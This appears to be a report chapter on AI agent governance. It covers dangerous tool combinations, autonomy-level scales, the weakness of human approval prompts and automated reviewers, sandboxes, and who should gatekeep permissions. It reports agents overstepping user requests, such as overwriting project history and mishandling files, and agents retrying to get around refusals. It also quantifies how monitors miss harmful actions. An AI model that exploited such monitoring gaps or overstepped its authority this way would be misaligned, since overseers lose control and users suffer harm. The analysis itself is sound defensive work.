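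Suppose that, of the firm's 20 tools, six read text from outsiders, four read private data, three can send information out and the other seven do none of these. Then 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 of the 1,140 possible triples complete the trifecta, or about 6 per cent. The sceptic is right that the other 94 per cent are harmless in this respect, but an agent with all 20 tools has all 72 dangerous triples, and an attacker needs only one of them.

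The reviewer can label each of the 20 tools once instead of examining those 72 combinations, then check whether an agent's tools together have all three labels. If they do, restricting the three tools that send information out breaks all 72. When someone adds a tool, she labels it and checks the agent's full set again.

Labels work only for dangers that somebody has already described. The trifecta doesn't cover an agent that can both edit the supplier list and pay the suppliers on it, so the firm has to add that pair to its own list of forbidden combinations. The firm will probably miss other combinations, and the time it saves on calculators and calendars is best spent looking for them among the tools that move money, delete records or change other agents' permissions. It doesn't need to search for combinations that make a shell with an open network connection dangerous, because the shell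 can supply all three parts of the trifecta by itself.

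## Autonomy levels as triggers for stricter safeguards

A firm that can't examine every grant with equal care needs a rule for deciding which ones go to a reviewer and how much the reviewer demands. Many researchers base that rule on autonomy. They sort agents into numbered levels and expect stronger safeguards at higher levels.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by what remains for the user to do.

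- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work and can take over any part of it.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to edit its work directly.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential.
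- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues see few good reasons to build a level 5 agent. One is a task so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Another is a closed environment from which the agent can't affect the outside world, although OpenAI believed in July that it had such an environment.

### The same number, three meanings

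In the ExxonMobil scheme, an agent's ability rating sets a ceiling, and the company picks an Allowed Autonomy Level at or below it. Zheng and colleagues argue that scales modelled on self-driving cars often merge ability and permission into one number. Some AI scales merge them openly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI becomes more general.

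ExxonMobil has held two systems one autonomy level below the highest they could operate at. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person supervises it and approves the consequential steps. The other advises oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but the company only lets it advise. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a wrongly sized part can't be taken back once it is down a well.

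In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) offers a scale from A0 to A4 for agents that trade shares, but doesn't claim it suits other fields.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: the person's part | Shajari: what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | Observe |
| 1 | Operator | "Hands on": starts every task | Analyse and propose |
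| 2 | Collaborator | "Instructions on": takes advice, then acts | Act after a person approves |
| 3 | Consultant | "Eyes on": supervises the agent's actions | Act alone within limits |
| 4 | Approver | "Mind on": sets goals and constraints | Act alone and delegate to other agents |
| 5 | Observer | "Mind off": sets policy | |

If the invoice agent does everything by itself but needs the bookkeeper to approve each payment, it is at level 2 on Shajari's scale, level 3 on Zheng and colleagues' scale and level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A regulation that required an outside review "from level 3" would be ambiguous unless it specified the scale.

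### A warning from self-driving cars

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 for people who controlled undersea vehicles remotely. Its best-known descendant is SAE International's J3016 standard, which grades cars from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself anywhere). At level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted.

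California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at level 3. Tesla told the state that its Full Self-Driving software was a level 2 system, so customers' use of it fell outside those rules. The standard permits this because a car's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how people use it. Level 2 assumes an attentive driver, but in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety regulator found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

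Level 3 has a different problem. It relies on someone who has stopped watching to take over quickly. An approver who returns to an agent's task after an hour away is in a similar position. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the driving scale with this in mind, so the software returns to an earlier stable state where a car would pull over safely. From level 3, the organisation must also have enough people to handle the cases the system passes to them.

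### What a level needs before it can trigger anything

A reviewer has to be able to observe an agent's autonomy level without relying on the developer's description. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that keeps computer services running, defines the level by the strongest behaviour the agent performs without a new human decision. A reviewer can check this in a log. For example, if the log records that an agent once deleted a live database without anyone's approval, the agent can't be classified as one that asks before acting.

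The level should also be hard to game, so that the cheapest way to get a lower rating is to reduce the risk.

Finally, each level has to require a stated safeguard, since otherwise the number is only a description. Feng and colleagues describe the roles well but leave many of the safeguards as open questions. *Soei* (2026) ties the evidence required of coding agents to their autonomy level. An agent that only suggests code needs none. An agent that hands back finished edits must have every claim about its work verified or flagged, and one that releases software unattended needs a signed record of where each piece came from.

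The next table shows one agent, which repairs faults in the small firm's online shop, at each of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The safeguards are illustrative, and each level also includes those in the rows above it.

| User's role | What the agent does when the checkout page breaks | Safeguards this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests code, which the developer enters | Read-only access and a log of suggestions |
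| Collaborator | Edits some files while the developer edits others | A separate working copy and a record of which edits were the agent's |
| Consultant | Writes the whole repair after asking the developer's preferences | Tests that the agent can't alter, and a flag on every unchecked claim |
| Approver | Prepares the release and waits for a yes before changing the live shop | Approval of that exact change only, a rehearsed way to restore the old version, and someone on call |
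| Observer | Repairs the live shop by itself at night | Limits outside the model on which pages it can change, automatic restoration if orders start failing, a tested off-switch and a review by someone outside the team |

The safeguards in the last two rows are strict mainly because the agent has access to the live shop. If it did the same work unattended on a copy that no customer used, the firm could drop nearly all of them.

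### A thermostat and a bank

A rule based only on autonomy would treat a thermostat more strictly than an agent that prepares transfers of a bank's funds for an employee to approve one by one, because the thermostat turns the heating on and off all day without anyone's approval.

Adding other factors doesn't help if the rule combines them badly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including system reach, reversibility and the scale of potential harm. So that many low scores can't offset a high one, a single score of 3, or autonomy at Feng and colleagues' level 5, puts the agent in the top tier, which calls for controls such as outside validation and perhaps board approval. But a heating agent built on a language model and left to run alone would be in the same tier as the bank's agent.

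Using autonomy levels to trigger stricter safeguards is flawed because autonomy does no harm by itself. It matters in proportion to the damage an agent could do before someone intervenes. A better rule would start with the potential damage and use autonomy only to set how strict the safeguards are.

1. *Reach.* How much damage could the agent do before a control outside the model stopped it? The answer has to count every copy of the agent and all its permissions together.
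2. *Reversibility.* Would someone notice a mistake in time and be able to undo it? A mistake that nobody notices doesn't get undone, so an action that nobody can check counts as hard to reverse.
3. *Autonomy.* Does a person decide on each consequential action, can a person at least step in, or can nobody step in before the effect?

| | A person decides on each action | A person can step in | Nobody can step in |
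|---|---|---|---|
| Small reach | No checkpoint | No checkpoint | No checkpoint, but a fixed outer limit |
| Wide reach, easy to undo | Logs and spot checks | A reviewer confirms that the undo works | The reviewer also requires automatic restoration |
| Wide reach, hard to undo | A reviewer requires a cap on losses and evidence that approvers can judge the requests | The reviewer also requires live monitoring and outside tests | Refusal until the reach shrinks or the effects can be undone |

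The thermostat belongs in the top row because at worst it causes a cold night or a large gas bill, so its owner needs only a maximum and a minimum temperature. The bank's agent starts in the bottom left cell, where it faces a checkpoint even under close supervision. If the bank stops approving each transfer, the agent moves to the right and the requirements grow. ExxonMobil's decisions also fit the table. The company allowed supervised action where it could check and reverse the results, and only advice where it could do neither.

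The thermostat's classification depends on where it is installed. In a vaccine store, the same device with the same autonomy could irreversibly spoil the stock. If an electricity company's agent controlled a million home thermostats, switching them all on at once could strain the grid. *AI-GRACE* (2026), another framework with five levels, requires a decision on authority to cover simultaneous actions, their sequence and the total exposure. It also notes that a recommendation can have serious consequences even if the agent carries out nothing, so an agent that only gives advice may still have a large reach.

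Somebody still has to decide what counts as "wide", and people will score the same agent differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their own examples illustrate it. They define transaction agents as able to execute financial actions, but give a typical one the lowest score for scope of action, which their rubric reserves for "read-only or advisory" systems. With that score, the agent falls in the middle tier. A score of 3, which the rubric gives for full authority to execute transactions, would have put it in the top tier.

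### When the label falls behind

An agent's real autonomy can rise while its label stays the same. Suppose the bookkeeper approves ten payments a day and spends three minutes on each. The business grows, and the agent now sends her 200 a day. If she still spends half an hour on them, she has nine seconds for each, so in practice the agent decides which payments go through, even though she formally approves them.

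The level can also become wrong without any change in the agent or its supervisor. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. When prices start to swing violently, the test results no longer show that the agent is safe to leave alone. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an agent's autonomy certificate, a third party's statement of the highest level at which it may run, when the agent's tools or surroundings change. Renewal wouldn't catch the bookkeeper's nine seconds, because the tools and surroundings haven't changed. Liu and colleagues concede that their score is a snapshot and recommend scoring again after significant changes.

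To catch drift, the firm has to recalculate the level from its records at regular intervals. Useful figures are the share of consequential actions that had a fresh human decision, the time each decision took and how often the person refused. None of these is conclusive, because six months without a refusal could mean either that the agent makes no mistakes or that the bookkeeper approves its actions without reading them.

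A single level for the whole agent also makes drift in its autonomy harder to see. The developers of the language model ZGCM-1 rated how independently AI had worked in 11 parts of their research, putting experiments and deployment at level 4 of 5 and architecture design at level 2. *ZGCM-1* (2026) concludes that a level describes a task better than it describes a whole workflow. If an agent moved up a level in one of the 11 parts, the average would barely change.

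### Automatic demotion

The case for automatically lowering an agent's level after an incident rests on how people act under pressure. In June, for example, OpenAI's responders let a misbehaving test continue. A rule that removed access before any investigation would not have depended on their judgement. In *Soei*, an agent loses its level when repeated tests or evidence from real use show that its results have worsened past a set limit, for example after a change of model. Demotion is also easy to administer under a scheme like ExxonMobil's, because it doesn't require a new assessment of the agent's abilities.

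Shajari tested such a mechanism with a simulated stockbroker. The agent began at A3 with a limit of 10,000 dollars per order. When the software received a signal that the market had entered unfamiliar conditions, it cut the agent to A1, lowered the limit to 1,000 dollars and withdrew its access to live trading. In a related test, the gateway blocked an order after such a cut even though it had authorised the order earlier. A second company that tolerated more risk could respond differently to the same signal, and in one test its policy kept the agent at A3 with a 5,000-dollar limit.

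These tests show that the mechanism works when it receives the right signal. The signals were fed in directly, so the tests don't show how often a real system would miss a signal or how late signals would arrive. Shajari, who has patent applications pending on the governance of autonomous agents, also did not measure how much legitimate work false alarms would interrupt. An attacker might deliberately trigger an alarm so that a company's security agent loses the power to block the attack.

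Demoting an agent halfway through a task can cause damage. An agent that is moving the shop's customer records to a new database may leave them split between two places. The firm therefore needs a safe stopping point for each kind of task, just as a self-driving car needs a safe place to stop, before it can rely on sudden demotion.

A team may also report fewer incidents if its agent loses autonomy after each one it reports. So demotion should depend, where possible, on events that software records, such as a blocked attempt to reach a forbidden server.

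How an agent regains autonomy should depend on why it lost it. Shajari's system restored the agent's authority once the market returned to normal, which makes sense when the cause is outside the agent. If the agent caused the incident, a week without another one is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, so a person should have to approve restoring its authority.

### Designs just below a line

Critics can object that any threshold encourages products that stop just short of it, as the driving levels did. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs the user to click once to approve. The first is at level 5 and the second at level 4, yet they pose similar risks. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, that one click could move an agent from the top tier to the middle one if it had no other high scores.

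When a developer avoids the stricter tier by adding an approval step, the rule has worked as intended if a person really considers each approval, but not if the approval is only a formality.

Gradual steps reduce the benefit of keeping an agent just below a line, since it then escapes only a little extra scrutiny. The three-factor rule also helps, because a bank that adds an empty approval step moves at most one or two columns in the table and stays in the bottom row, where a reviewer asks whether the approvers can judge the requests. To leave the bottom row, the bank would have to cap the transfers or make them reversible, and either change would reduce the possible loss. It might still try to split one large permission among ten agents with small reach, so the rule counts them together.

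### Have the scales been tested?

Researchers have tested parts of some scales, mostly to see whether different people assign the same levels. They usually measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The best result comes from *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which sorted what 448 Microsoft developers wrote about AI in their work onto a five-level scale. Two researchers and a panel of three language models followed a fixed sequence of tests, such as whether the developer demanded approval before the AI's work took effect, and their agreement on a sample reached an alpha of 0.93. But they were classifying stated preferences, which are easier to sort than the behaviour of a running agent.

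Agreement was much lower when people had to judge cases for themselves. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three people read 156 scenarios and chose whether an agent should act, ask, request something it lacked or refuse. Their alpha was 0.437, and it rose only to 0.543 when the only choice was whether to act. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), experts rated how much human involvement work tasks would need, and their alpha was 0.511. If reviewers agree no better than this about when an agent should ask first, two similar agents could easily get different safeguards. Zheng and colleagues list consistency between reviewers as future work.

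Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure an agent's level directly, but they had not run it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. Otherwise, testers add a little more human help in each round until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is a poor guide to how much supervision it has. A clumsy agent that its owner leaves running all night would fail the early rounds and get a low level, even though it needs more safeguards than a competent one.

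In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents, using public documents and, where possible, demonstrations. They did not test how the agents behaved, so the index can't show whether a product's real autonomy matches its description.

None of these studies compares harm across autonomy levels or shows that adding safeguards at a given level prevents incidents. To do that, researchers would need developers' records of what went wrong at each level. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in, and they found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents.

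## Whether step-by-step human approval holds

The invented bookkeeper with nine seconds for each payment operates the simplest kind of checkpoint. The agent stops before a consequential action, shows a person what it plans to do, and waits for an answer. If people reliably refused bad requests, a firm could give an agent wide permissions and rely on approval to keep it safe.

Most of the data on how people respond to approval requests comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked its user before every file change and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic was measuring its own product and benefits when customers let agents do more, so its figures need checking against any available outside work.

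### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources: 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface, and records of Claude Code sessions. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages.)

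Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking each action to watching the work. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people are supervising for safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Watching also works only if the person can step in before the damage is done, which is hard when an action, such as a payment, takes only a moment.

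A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the customers' tool calls, and 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements from single calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats 73 per cent as an upper limit. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones, where a mistake is probably harder to spot.

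### Do people read the requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

By June 2026, 48 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run any shell command, or do something practically equivalent, without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

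To test attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the software showed the tester a clearly dangerous command in place of a real request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

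Step-by-step approval did much better in an outside experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). People who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of 238 requests that went beyond what the user had asked for, so they stopped about 60 per cent. Step-by-step approval also beat permission rules that participants wrote themselves, which stopped 25 percentage points less overreach among the first 94 participants (95 per cent confidence interval about 10 to 40 points).

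The two experiments' different results may come from how many bad requests people faced. In the outside study, each participant in the step-by-step group faced seven, while Anthropic's testers faced one, sometimes after dozens of harmless requests. People seem able to judge requests when bad ones are common, but bad requests are rare in ordinary work.

### Why attention runs out

The number of requests is the most obvious reason step-by-step approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. These reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval ends well.

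In 31 of the reports the request was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that file edits and plans come with the most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, while most requests show one line of raw command. Consistent with this, Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, although some of them probably just prefer a different design.

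Even when requests are clear, reviewers pay less attention over time if few requests are harmful. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones she examines. If she examines a share *a* of the requests and approves the rest unread, she catches 5*a* of the ten harmful ones.

| Share of requests examined | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests approved | Time at 30 seconds each |
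|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5 | 83 hours |
| Half | 2.5 | 7.5 | 42 hours |
| One in ten | 0.5 | 9.5 | 8 hours |
| None | 0 | 10 | none |

On these assumptions, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment would mean that testers went from examining about a third of requests to a tenth.

Even an attentive reviewer must read 2,000 requests, which takes nearly 17 hours, for each harmful one she catches. At 100 requests a day, she would meet a harmful one every ten working days and catch one every 20, and she might never learn about those she missed. Clicking "yes" without reading is right 99.9 per cent of the time and saves her most of an hour a day, so asking her to concentrate harder is unlikely to work for long.

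She will also wrongly refuse some harmless requests. If she does this with 1 per cent of the harmless requests she examines, then even at full attention she refuses about 100 harmless requests for every five harmful ones, and her colleagues will complain about the wrongful refusals.

### Organisations that have stopped asking

Many companies have already dropped some approvals. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70 per cent said they now let AI take some actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work.

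Giving up approval beforehand is easier to defend if someone can check the agent's actions afterwards. While 84 per cent of respondents said they could see what their AI systems access, only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If the approval and audit answers both came from the whole sample, at least a fifth of the organisations had loosened approval without being able to audit everything. The outside expert Zorz quotes on these results works for Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches and so has an interest in the problem. The answers are also managers' impressions of their own controls rather than audit findings.

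### What the products offer

Commercial agents usually leave users a choice between frequent permission requests and automatic decisions, and Michael and Roesner encountered both in their walkthroughs for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, didn't let them set any permissions for the browser and opened Gmail without asking.

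The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but a language model sometimes made the approval decision without telling the user. In one case it approved creating an email draft. Codex had a clearly marked automatic reviewer that was off by default, but users could only turn it on for all tools at once.

Twelve of the 21 research systems in the survey were designed to spare users the work of specifying permissions, and only three relied on the user to approve actions as they came up. The commercial agents have since moved in the same direction. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

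### Asking only about irreversible steps

If about 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible and only those need approval, the reviewer has 80 requests to read instead of 10,000, which takes her 40 minutes. If all ten harmful requests were among them, one in eight would be harmful, and reading them would be worth her time.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how to decide which actions need a person's approval. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then approves those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. If the categories are too coarse, the software blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, someone has to keep maintaining them.

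The weak point of requiring approval only for irreversible steps is deciding which steps are reversible. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that in a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, 88 per cent said they couldn't roll back agents' actions without disrupting their systems. Rubrik, which ran the survey, sells backup and recovery software and so has a commercial interest in that result. Even so, a firm that has never practised restoring its customer database shouldn't list edits to it as reversible. An agent can also do harm through steps that each look harmless, such as copying raw invoices into a report, so a reviewer approving an irreversible step also needs to see the steps that led to it.

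### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder without review. A separate model reviews everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, tuned to err towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decisions. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

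When Anthropic gave this automated reviewer the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The tired human testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

The reviewer did worse on real cases, missing 17 per cent of the 52 actions Anthropic collected in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes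 changes to live systems themselves.

The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Applied to the earlier calculation, these rates give about eight harmful requests caught and 40 harmless ones blocked. One in six of those 48 would be harmful, which could give a person who saw only those requests a reason to read them. Claude Code usually returns the refusal to the agent instead, which looks for another route. It asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

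Letting an agent try again after a refusal keeps work moving, but each new attempt is another chance for a harmful action to be missed. At a 17 per cent miss rate, at least one of three independent harmful attempts would get through 43 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and most second tries are probably safer than the first. Still, participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents tried to get around a refusal, so a refusal should cover the outcome as well as the particular command.

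Anthropic gives two further comparisons, which are weaker evidence:

- Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and a model graded the harm.
- In a prompt-injection test by an outside firm, none of the attacks on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Without the reviewer the latest Claude models gave way only 0.09 per cent of the time, so the models deserve most of the credit.

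### Sandboxes

A sandbox lets an agent work within set limits without asking for approval at each step. The firm decides once which folders and servers the agent can reach, and the operating system enforces the limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The remaining requests probably matter more, because the agent makes them when an action would cross the boundary.

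The sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. With an open network, a hijacked agent could send out the passwords it finds. If it can change any file, it could tamper with the system and gain network access.

Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new tool, and an agent has to leave it to work on a live system. Sandboxes also fail when the configuration is wrong, as it was in Anthropic's tests at Irregular. But a wrong setting is in one place, so it is easier to find and test than the mistakes a tired reviewer makes across thousands of approvals.

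### Delayed execution

A firm can also let an agent act without approval but delay the effect. The invoice agent could queue its payments until five o'clock the next day, and the bookkeeper would receive them in one list and could cancel any of them. Seeing them together, she might notice 40 payments to one supplier that she would have approved one at a time. The protection doesn't depend only on her, because a supplier might phone or the bank might query a payment before the money leaves.

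Delaying actions works for payments, emails to customers and deletions, but not for an urgent security fix or a task in which the agent needs the result of one step before it can plan the next. If nobody reads the list of pending actions or questions any of them, the same payments go out a day later.

### Should a rule require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve each step an agent takes, because such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so the argument serves its interests, but its case against universal approval is sound. A person required to approve all 10,000 requests would approve most of them without reading them.

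Anthropic's alternative is harder to enforce. An inspector can count signatures, but almost any office with a stop button could count as "in a position to intervene." A firm could make the standard testable by copying Anthropic's experiment, planting a fake dangerous request among every 100 real ones and recording how many its reviewers refuse. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to check whether screeners notice them. In the earlier example, the fake requests would also make alarms about eleven times as common, which gives the reviewer a better reason to read.

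## Who should control the checkpoint

Planted requests can show whether the bookkeeper reads what she approves, but she still works for a firm that wants its invoices paid. All six candidates for holding the power to refuse have some reason to say yes: the company that developed the model, the organisation that deploys the agent, the person who uses it, the resource owner (such as a bank), an independent certifier or auditor, and the state.

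Suppose the small firm wants to raise its invoice agent's payment limit from $300 to $10,000. The table compares how well placed each candidate is to judge such a request.

| Gatekeeper | Does it know what is being granted? | Can it refuse? | What does it gain from saying yes? | Can it keep up? | Who answers for its mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows the model, but rarely sees a customer's settings | Yes for its own staff and products, otherwise mainly by cutting a customer off | Sales and faster research | Yes, through limits built into the product | The developer, if anyone can trace the harm to it |
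| Deploying organisation | Knows the task and its own systems, less about the model | Yes, because it controls the settings | Saved labour | Yes, with written rules | Usually the organisation |
| User | Knows what she wants, but often not what a permission allows | Yes, for her own accounts | Convenience | Only for a few requests a day | Often the user, who bears the loss, or her employer |
| Resource owner | Sees each request, but not the reason for it | Yes, on its own system | Fees and customers | Yes, with automatic checks | Depends on contract and law |
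| Certifier or auditor | Knows what the applicant shows it | Only if somebody insists on its approval | Fees, if the applicant pays | No, it needs days or months | Mostly its own reputation |
| State | Knows very little about single grants | Yes, by law | Economic growth, or its own use of agents | No | Officials, through courts and elections |

The deployer and the user know most about the grant of tools, permissions or autonomy, but they also gain most from it. The certifier and the state are more detached, but they would learn about the new limit late, if at all.

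### Companies as their own gatekeepers

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in December 2023 and written by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was an early proposal for dividing the work among the model developer, the system deployer (who builds and runs the agent) and the user. One company may play several of these roles. The paper suggests that these parties test whether an agent suits its task, limit what it can do, require approval for some actions and keep the ability to shut it down. It also argues that at least one human or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

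The paper did not bind anyone, including OpenAI, and left many questions about each practice open. In a talk for the OpenAI Forum, a contributor to the paper described policy research as working out how society, not only individual companies, should handle increasingly capable AI.

A developer can set a ceiling for all its customers at once, for example by refusing to offer a payment tool that runs unattended. It can't judge whether a particular firm needs a 10,000-dollar limit, because it has never seen the firm's bills. But when a developer's own staff run its agents on its own servers, the developer is also the deployer, the user's employer and the resource owner. The first four rows of the table then describe a single company, and laws on internal use leave most of the judgement to it.

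Singapore puts the main responsibility on deployers. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users use agents responsibly. Limiting the risks includes restricting an agent's tools, data and autonomy, and deciding in advance when a person must approve its actions. An organisation remains legally responsible for what its agents do.

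The firm using the invoice agent can see that its largest regular bill is 2,000 dollars, so a limit of 10,000 dollars serves no purpose. But the firm also saves the bookkeeper's time by giving the agent too much authority, and no outsider would know.

Some deployers don't know that they are deploying agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they give no figure. They argue that directors ought to know, so ignorance wouldn't excuse them. They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Such liability gives a deployer a reason to refuse agents risky permissions, provided the victims notice the harm and can trace it.

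### The user and the resource owner

Most people in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, which counts against making the user the only gatekeeper. Users are better at setting a limit once, on a subject they understand. A bookkeeper may not know what a shell script does, but she knows that no supplier should receive 10,000 dollars in one payment. Users who are employees also have less to lose than an owner, since the money isn't theirs.

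The bank differs from the other five candidates. It is outside the firm, and every payment from the account has to pass through it. It can apply a limit automatically, and it has little to gain from a payment that later turns out to be fraudulent. But it doesn't know whether the firm owes the money, and if the agent logs in as the bookkeeper, the bank may not know that an agent is involved. Websites and smaller services may also find it much harder than a bank to enforce refusals.

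### Certificates and number plates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for AI agents. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a new version. The certificate would be included with the agent's other data, and other developers and agents could read it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be a government agency such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

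The scheme would give outsiders better information than the developer's own description. But a certificate that records autonomy can miss a change in the potential damage. The invoice agent has the same tools and asks for the same approvals whether its limit is 300 or 10,000 dollars, so its certificate could remain valid even if the limit were raised. A company that certified agents for a fee would also have a reason to be lenient, because developers could take their business to a less strict rival.

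A certificate stops nothing unless somebody refuses to deal with agents that lack one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to browsers, which warn people about websites without a secure connection. They propose three connected pieces:

- *Identity binding* links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a number plate and a register link a car to a driver.
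- *Certification* makes claims about an agent that others can verify and the issuer can revoke, such as which tools it can access and how much autonomy somebody has authorised.
- An *agent ID* identifies the agent and holds or links to this information.

The ID would belong to one running instance of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different users and tools. The user's identity wouldn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when, say, a court needed it.

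With such an ID, the bank could see that a request came from an agent authorised to pay up to 300 dollars for the firm. It could then refuse a payment of 5,000 dollars even if the firm's own software had failed to block it. The same information would help after a mistake. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had proposed identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. Chan and colleagues concede that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and that people can strip identifying data from what an agent sends.

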